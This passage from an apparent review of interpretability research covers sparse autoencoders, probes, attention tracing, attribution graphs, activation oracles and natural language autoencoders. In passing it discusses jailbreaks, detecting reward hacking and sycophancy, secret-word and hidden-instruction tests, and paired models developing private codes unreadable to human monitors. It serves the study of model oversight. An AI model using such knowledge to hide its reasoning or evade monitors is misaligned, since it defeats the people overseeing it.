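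Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 dictionaries by how much damage ablating them caused. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The dashboards for the most important features would therefore mostly describe features that depend on the training seed.

The same signal flatters the reconstruction score. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

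$$\text{total unexplained share} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share of everything else}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance in the activations. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the information about the text would be.

To repair this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An older type of SAE, which penalises the strengths of features but doesn't limit how many are active, hardly had the problem. Its penalty discourages the two-feature solution, which in the example above needs a total strength of 14.1 instead of 10. The reconstruction scores of several public collections, including Gemma Scope,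 show little of the distortion. The repair doesn't make whole dictionaries reproducible, since the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

### Probes on activations and probes on features

A safety researcher can't tell from any of these figures whether a dictionary has lost a particular concept. A more direct test is to train one probe on the raw activations and another on the SAE's features, using the same labelled examples. If the probe on raw activations does better, the dictionary has lost or scattered some of the relevant information.

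In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on harmful intent in users' prompts. They reported that probes on raw activations were nearly perfect and that SAE probes did worse. They had expected the opposite on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) absent from the training examples, because they thought a probe built on a few meaningful features would rely less on accidental patterns in those examples. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

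Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They asked whether someone who picks the method that does best on validation data would get better results with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks and do slightly worse overall than without them. Adding SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either, and they did no better than other methods when some labels were wrong.

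The result depends on how the probes combine tokens:

| Comparison | Tasks on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe takes each feature's highest value over all tokens | 19.6% |
| Raw probe also learns which tokens to weight | 8.7% |

A dictionary can lose part of a concept, as a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" shows. In English, a sentence with the phrase "living room" had a 0.99 chance of scoring higher on this feature than one without it. On French translations, the chance fell to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.5) because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

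A feature can also track a concept more accurately than a probe does. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature repeatedly disagreed with the labels. A majority vote of three language models found 25% of the labels wrong, and on those sentences the single feature far outperformed the raw probe, presumably because the probe had learned to copy the mistakes. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

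Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, obtained a better result for SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested a GPT-4o dictionary of about half a million features, trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes that used each feature's highest value over the text outperformed probes on raw activations. Asking the model about the text first and then probing its activations worked better still, but took more computation.

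This weakens the case that SAEs always lose, and a larger dictionary trained on chats may account for some of the difference. But Tillman and Mossing's raw probes used the last token or simple pooling. They did not report a raw probe that learns which tokens to weight, and that baseline more than halved the SAE's wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Current evidence suggests that a dictionary usually keeps enough information to detect a common concept, but that a probe on the raw activations is the safer choice for anyone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

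### Are the model's own neurons legible enough?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field may not need dictionaries. The case for dictionaries depends on superposition, the idea that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata helped find early evidence for it in InceptionV1, an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this interpretation is wrong because no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

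Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

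For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons expanding what they detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

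Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far below the strongest activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the doubts about judging SAE features by their strongest examples also apply to neurons. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Finding legible neurons also wouldn't settle whether superposition occurs. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition, so polysemanticity and superposition need separate evidence. Even if every neuron responded to only one concept, the model could still represent other concepts as patterns across many neurons. A count of legible neurons doesn't show whether a concept such as bluffing has its own neuron.

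Comparing neurons with SAE features on known concepts would help settle the question. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one such comparison, by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), which found that neurons in GPT-2 Small separated facts about geography better than SAE features did. That result supports Cammarata's view, but it covers one kind of fact in one small, old model.

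## What is lost when features are viewed one at a time?

An accurate dashboard for every concept in a model would still not explain how the model gets from one concept to another. This gap is clearest in attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes a query from the activation at the current token and a key from the activation at each token up to that point. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Researchers say that a head attends to the positions with high weights. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the activation at the current token and $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the activation at an earlier one, the score is, apart from a fixed scaling,

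$$s = (\mathbf{W}_Q\,\mathbf{x}_q)\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{x}_k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\,\mathbf{W}_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

where $\mathbf{W}_{QK} = \mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K$ is a fixed matrix for each head. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of feature directions. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ at the current token and feature $j$ has strength $g_j$ at the earlier one, multiplying out gives

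$$s = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\,\mathbf{W}_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + \text{terms for the bias and the reconstruction error}$$

The number in brackets belongs to a pair of features and a particular head, so it appears on neither feature's page.

Take a model with two numbers in its residual stream. A feature for the word "Aunt" has the direction $(1,0)$, and a feature for the names of aunts has the direction $(0,1)$. If "Aunt" is the current token, "Sally" is an earlier one, and both features have strength 1, then for one possible head

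$$s = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = 3$$

A token with neither feature scores 0, so "Sally" gets about 20 times as much weight ($e^3 \approx 20$). If the 3 were −3, "Sally" would get about a twentieth of the other token's weight, but neither dashboard would change, because none of their panels uses this head's matrix.

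### Tracing attention to pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For any head and any two tokens, they list the largest terms, with the labels of each term's two features side by side.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The attention heads responsible combine a general match for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their attention scores. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

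In a second example, the model's judgement depends on a pair of features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The banana and yellow features together raise the attention scores of the first set and lower those of the second, while banana and red do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

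Dashboards show part of this. Later in the computation, Haiku has features for plausible properties and for discordant statements, each with its own dashboard page. A reader could learn from these pages that the model had detected a mismatch, but not how it did so.

The expansion explains an attention head's score for one token, but its attention weight on that token also depends on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases. The expansion is also long. With 300 features active at each of two tokens, a single score is the sum of 90,000 products, one for each pair of features.

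### Dashboards for attention

One way to shorten the lists is to learn features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried this in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 Anthropic note, and called it QK diagonalization. They struggled to reproduce a head's attention weights accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all the accuracy they achieved, and adding more hardly helped. These pairs handled induction, the kind of copying in the Aunt Sally example, and many were easy to interpret, such as one that dealt only with surnames.

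A 2024 forum post, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, describes learning query features and key features separately, then using a mask to keep only some of the pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, and uses these to explain individual attention scores.

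A single attention head may also be the wrong unit to study. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each learned feature to use only one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A dictionary trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. Both results suggest that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, or even several layers.

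*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a layer's attention heads with thousands of smaller ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Each small head writes along a single direction, so it can have a dashboard like an ordinary feature's. Neuronpedia now hosts these dashboards for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Hovering over a token in the top-activating texts shows its attention pattern, and a separate panel lists the query features, key features and pairs that contribute most to the attention score. This provides information that ordinary feature dashboards lack, though only for one prompt at a time.

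A more direct approach is to build a dashboard for each of the model's own attention heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this for Haiku 3.5 and released a version for Google's Gemma 3 1B. Each dashboard shows which tokens a head attends from and to, along with example texts, and the full tool can break down any attention score into feature pairs. The attention patterns come straight from the model, so reconstruction error does not affect them, but they can still be hard to interpret.

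One attention head in Haiku seemed to connect places with people and other places. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it attended strongly to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features onto "a". The largest feature pair showed that this head was matching those features with a feature for Ivory Coast. When the researchers changed Ivory Coast to Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so the head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit, but Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case.

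Before tracing this example, Luger and colleagues had tested the head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the activations for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47. Someone comparing features for France and Paris would reasonably expect them to increase attention from the country to the city, but in this head they would reduce it.

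The head's ordinary top-activating texts fit this account much less well, and the researchers think they have found only part of what it does. Even an apparently simple behaviour can have an unexpected limit. Another head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its examples and feature pairs suggest that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested all of them, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

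### How an attribution graph connects features

The other main part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time. An SAE feature usually passes through a great many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so it is hard to tell how one feature affects the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with a transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

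$$|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

A transcoder's features can stand in for an MLP's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use these features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect each other on one prompt. They replace every MLP with transcoder features and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. Then they add whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model.

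With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and is connected to a target feature $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

and all the edges into $t$ add up to its strength before its threshold is applied. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" gets 3 from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 0.5 from reconstruction error. "Texas" then accounts for two-thirds of its input. The error appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs or label of its own.

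The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. They measure each node's influence by multiplying these values along every path from it to the output and adding up the results. Then they keep the nodes and edges with the most influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes.

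*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dashboards could show that a "Texas" feature is active, but it might be active only because Texas is associated with Dallas. The paper's graph of connections between features links "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step.

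Graphs are also useful when no single feature represents the answer. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5, and other features that promote answers in roughly the right range. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues first thought the 6-and-9 feature detected sums ending in 5, because its top-activating texts contained such sums. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, a check that isn't available for a concept such as refusal.

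### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

Attention causes many of the failures. Because the graphs treat attention weights as fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the original graph showed little more than Haiku saying "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer B back to the letter B in the list, without explaining why Haiku chose that option.

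Kamath and colleagues' feature pairs fill in part of this gap. The heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens for 1945, and moving that feature to another option changes the answer. But error nodes hide much of how the model identified 1945 as correct. Adding the pairs also required a different kind of graph, because information can pass between two distant features through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders. This limits each connection to a single layer, but the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

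Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attention effects between features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. That makes its graphs much easier to read, though they describe the retrained model, not the original.

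A graph can also omit a feature whose inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a question adds 2 to the input of one "can't answer" feature and a famous name adds −3. The total is −1, so the feature stays at zero and does not appear in the graph. With an unfamiliar name, the total would be 2, and the model would be more likely to decline to answer. If the model invents a fact about someone whose name is barely familiar, the best explanation may be that this feature stayed inactive.

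Ordinary dashboards also fail to show which features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They knew to make this comparison because they already suspected that familiarity mattered. Without such a guess, an investigator would have to consider tens of millions of inactive features. The researchers suggest looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed.

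Reconstruction error can make a graph useless for explaining a behavior. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku still refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The replacement may also produce the same output as the model through different steps. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the real model and measured how other features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, which is good evidence that its connections reflect real influence in the model. In a separate test, they made the same change to the model and to its replacement. The effects were still similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers, so a long chain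 in a graph needs more checking than a single link.

### Computation spread over several layers

A model often repeats or strengthens the same information over many layers. Given an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The dashboards for these features might carry identical labels, so a reader couldn't tell whether the features were duplicates or successive steps.

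Cross-layer transcoders merge such chains. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and each $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ holds their directions for one output layer. A feature that would otherwise need seven entries can now have one. For a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On another prompt, the share of influence that the researchers could trace back to the prompt without running into an error node rose from 37% to 61%.

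Merging can also remove real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the layer-by-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts strengthen each other. The simpler cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

Google DeepMind has since released multi-layer dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, partly so that outside researchers can study behaviour that spans layers. A graph can also be built without a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and finds that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons clearly worse than transcoder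 features, even after discarding weak activations. One advantage of neurons is that the model itself computes with them, so a graph built from them doesn't depend on a replacement that may work differently.

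## Can a second model describe activations in plain language?

Dashboards, lenses and attribution graphs all describe an activation with items from a fixed list, such as features or tokens, and leave the reader to work out what the items mean together. A language model that takes in an activation and writes about it is not limited to such a list. Researchers have trained two kinds of these models. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. Both produce fluent sentences even when they are wrong about the activation, and much of the later research therefore concerns how far to trust their output.

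### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it to accept activations as well as text. A prompt to the oracle gives a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's own computation, the researchers add each activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the oracle's activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ at the matching placeholder:

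$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + |\mathbf{h}_i|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{|\mathbf{v}_i|}$$

The fraction rescales $\mathbf{v}_i$ to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by $|\mathbf{h}_i|$ gives it the same length as the activation it is added to. One oracle can therefore handle activations from different layers, and the difference between two activations, without adjustment.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answered questions about instructions that a chatbot had received, such as what tone to take, and in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The largest group trained it to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which requires no labelling because the answers are already in the text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3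 70B.

The researchers then tested the oracles on information that the text doesn't state. In a test called Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word without using it. In another, a model has learned facts about 100 fictional people through extra training, and the prompt contains only a name. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way.

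| What the oracle had to report | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% (best earlier method using internals) |
| A secret instruction, encoded in the prompt | 59% | 52% (best earlier method using internals) |
| Facts about a fictional person, from the name | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy of the model) |

A prompting trick that needs no access to the model's internals did better than the oracle on the secret instruction. The last row is for open models; an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores on fictional people may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. The models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance when the researchers put the questions in yes-or-no form.

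### Vague answers, invented details and recovered text

People who tried oracles on other tasks were less impressed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) takes up their main complaints, that oracles often gave answers too general to be wrong and often invented details. Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because an oracle can recover nearby text from an activation and answer from that. Suppose a model writes "I'm not sure the bridge will hold" and the oracle reports that the model is worried about a bridge. The oracle may have recovered a few of those words and guessed the rest, which anyone could do from the transcript.

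An oracle may also infer things that the model under study did not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might combine those facts itself, and the answer would then describe the oracle's inference.

Bauer and colleagues traced some of these problems to the training questions. Many were about details of a prompt that the activations probably didn't contain, which taught the oracle to guess. They replaced these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle receives activations only from the first part, so it has to find signs in them of what the model is about to write.

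They also released AObench, a set of tests in which recovering text helps as little as possible. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the new questions alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Other changes, including activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection, brought it to 0.435. The oracle invented more details at first because it was making more specific claims, but its score for avoiding them then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% over the later changes.

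It is unclear how much the extra layers contributed. The full paper reports a gain from them, but the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* lists them as a preliminary negative result. The choice of training questions also matters. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle trained on the paper's own questions was much better at detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) than one trained on an existing set, but worse on the four other tests.

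Some of the apparent failures came from the way earlier tests scored the answers. Oracles built on Qwen tend to say "No" to everything, so the original oracle was right only 50% of the time on one test of sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement). But given one sycophantic case and one honest one, it leaned more towards "Yes" on the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

Repeated sampling also helps with invented details. On Taboo, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time when it read a single token. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, though only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. But they found that oracles trained for one narrow task did no better than simple probes, and that reading the model's written reasoning was often sufficient.

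### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and its user needs to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an Anthropic study, avoid both requirements by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. They train together to reduce

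$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } |\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)|^2 \quad \text{with } z \text{ sampled from } \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The average runs over many activations from one layer, each rescaled to length 1. The design resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of active features. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

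$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

An FVE of 1 is a perfect copy, and 0 is no better than always answering with the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

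From then on, training uses no reference descriptions. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with lower reconstruction error more likely. Suppose the original activation is $(1, 0)$. If the reconstructor turns "a poem about a rabbit" into $(0.8, 0.6)$, the squared error is $0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4$. If it turns "a poem" into $(0.6, 0.8)$, the error is 0.8, so training makes the description with the rabbit more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting style. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

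### A model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. The mention of vodka was probably not the trigger, because the explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne.

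The researchers counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Nothing in the prompts justified such persistent mentions, so the researchers suspected the training data. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found examples like this. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of the cause.

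A dictionary with a feature for Russian speakers might have revealed the same fixation. The NLA's advantage was that nobody had to think of nationality first. Individual sentences in NLA explanations are often wrong, so it matters that the conclusion rested on a theme that recurred throughout each conversation and on independent evidence.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a faithful description?

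If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain information about that activation, but it can still be false. If the verbaliser writes "a poem about a rabbit, published in 1987" and the reconstructor ignores the false date, the error is still 0.4. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a wrong description can be sufficient too.

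The two models could develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader can't see. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), however, reports private codes in all five runs of a small artificial setting where the true content was known. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true statements but got much less information from the false wording that served as code.

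Fabrication is a more common problem. According to Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, quoted in the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the input text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA might cite a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

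In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. These figures probably overstate how many claims are false, since a correct claim about what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text so far. But many claims are clearly wrong. For example, one source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation correctly states that the text is about a real name but gives three different incorrect names.

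The forum post tested the link between reconstruction and truth more directly, by asking Claude for false summaries in the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the normal NLA, 7.6% were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The FVE may have stayed high partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67, so the rest of an explanation may add little to the score. Reinforcement learning does remove some useless text. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space and was always the same.

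Two experiments measured how much the reconstruction depends on single claims in an explanation. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released NLA, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared each explanation with explanations of other conversations, and the right one gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. The original explanation did better than a copy with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. An NLA's score is therefore good evidence of whether an explanation has the right subject, but almost no evidence of whether a particular sentence in it is true.

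Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. They compared the explanations for the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more often true. All of these checks use claims about the input text, because anyone can compare those with the text. Safety researchers care most about claims that can't be checked this way, such as what a model believes or intends, and nobody knows whether those are more or less reliable. There is indirect evidence for some of them. For example, editing the planned rhyme in an explanation and adding the resulting change to the model's activations can alter the rhyme the model writes.

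### Attempts to reduce the inventions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made explanations substantially more accurate by having a language model compare claims with the source text and reward the true ones. But when they did this throughout training, the NLA's explanations became vague and hedged, much like those of the early oracles, so they now do it only for the last 50 steps. Their improved NLA also reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and it did better than the original on most of their tests.

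Some of these tests suggest that NLAs can reveal information the model can't report itself. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's author more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay. The same was true for the age of a blog's author and the period of a book. Every score rose in the first 100 steps of training, but some, including the one for the methods behind mental arithmetic, then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

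The standard score can fail to reward true information, so Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from a copy of the activation. If the noise makes it hard to tell right from up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right. Across three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

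### Compared with a dashboard

Free text's main advantage is that a sentence can state a relation, such as who owes whom, which a list of words or features leaves open. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts that differ in the relevant answer. They gave a reader model either the right explanation or the one for the similar text. The right explanation made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong explanation did after the warm start, and about 3 to 11 times as probable after the first few hundred training steps. So NLAs convey some distinctions of this kind. A verbaliser may also be able to use information that isn't stored as a simple direction, which an SAE would miss. But some information, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour, might be hard to put into words at all.

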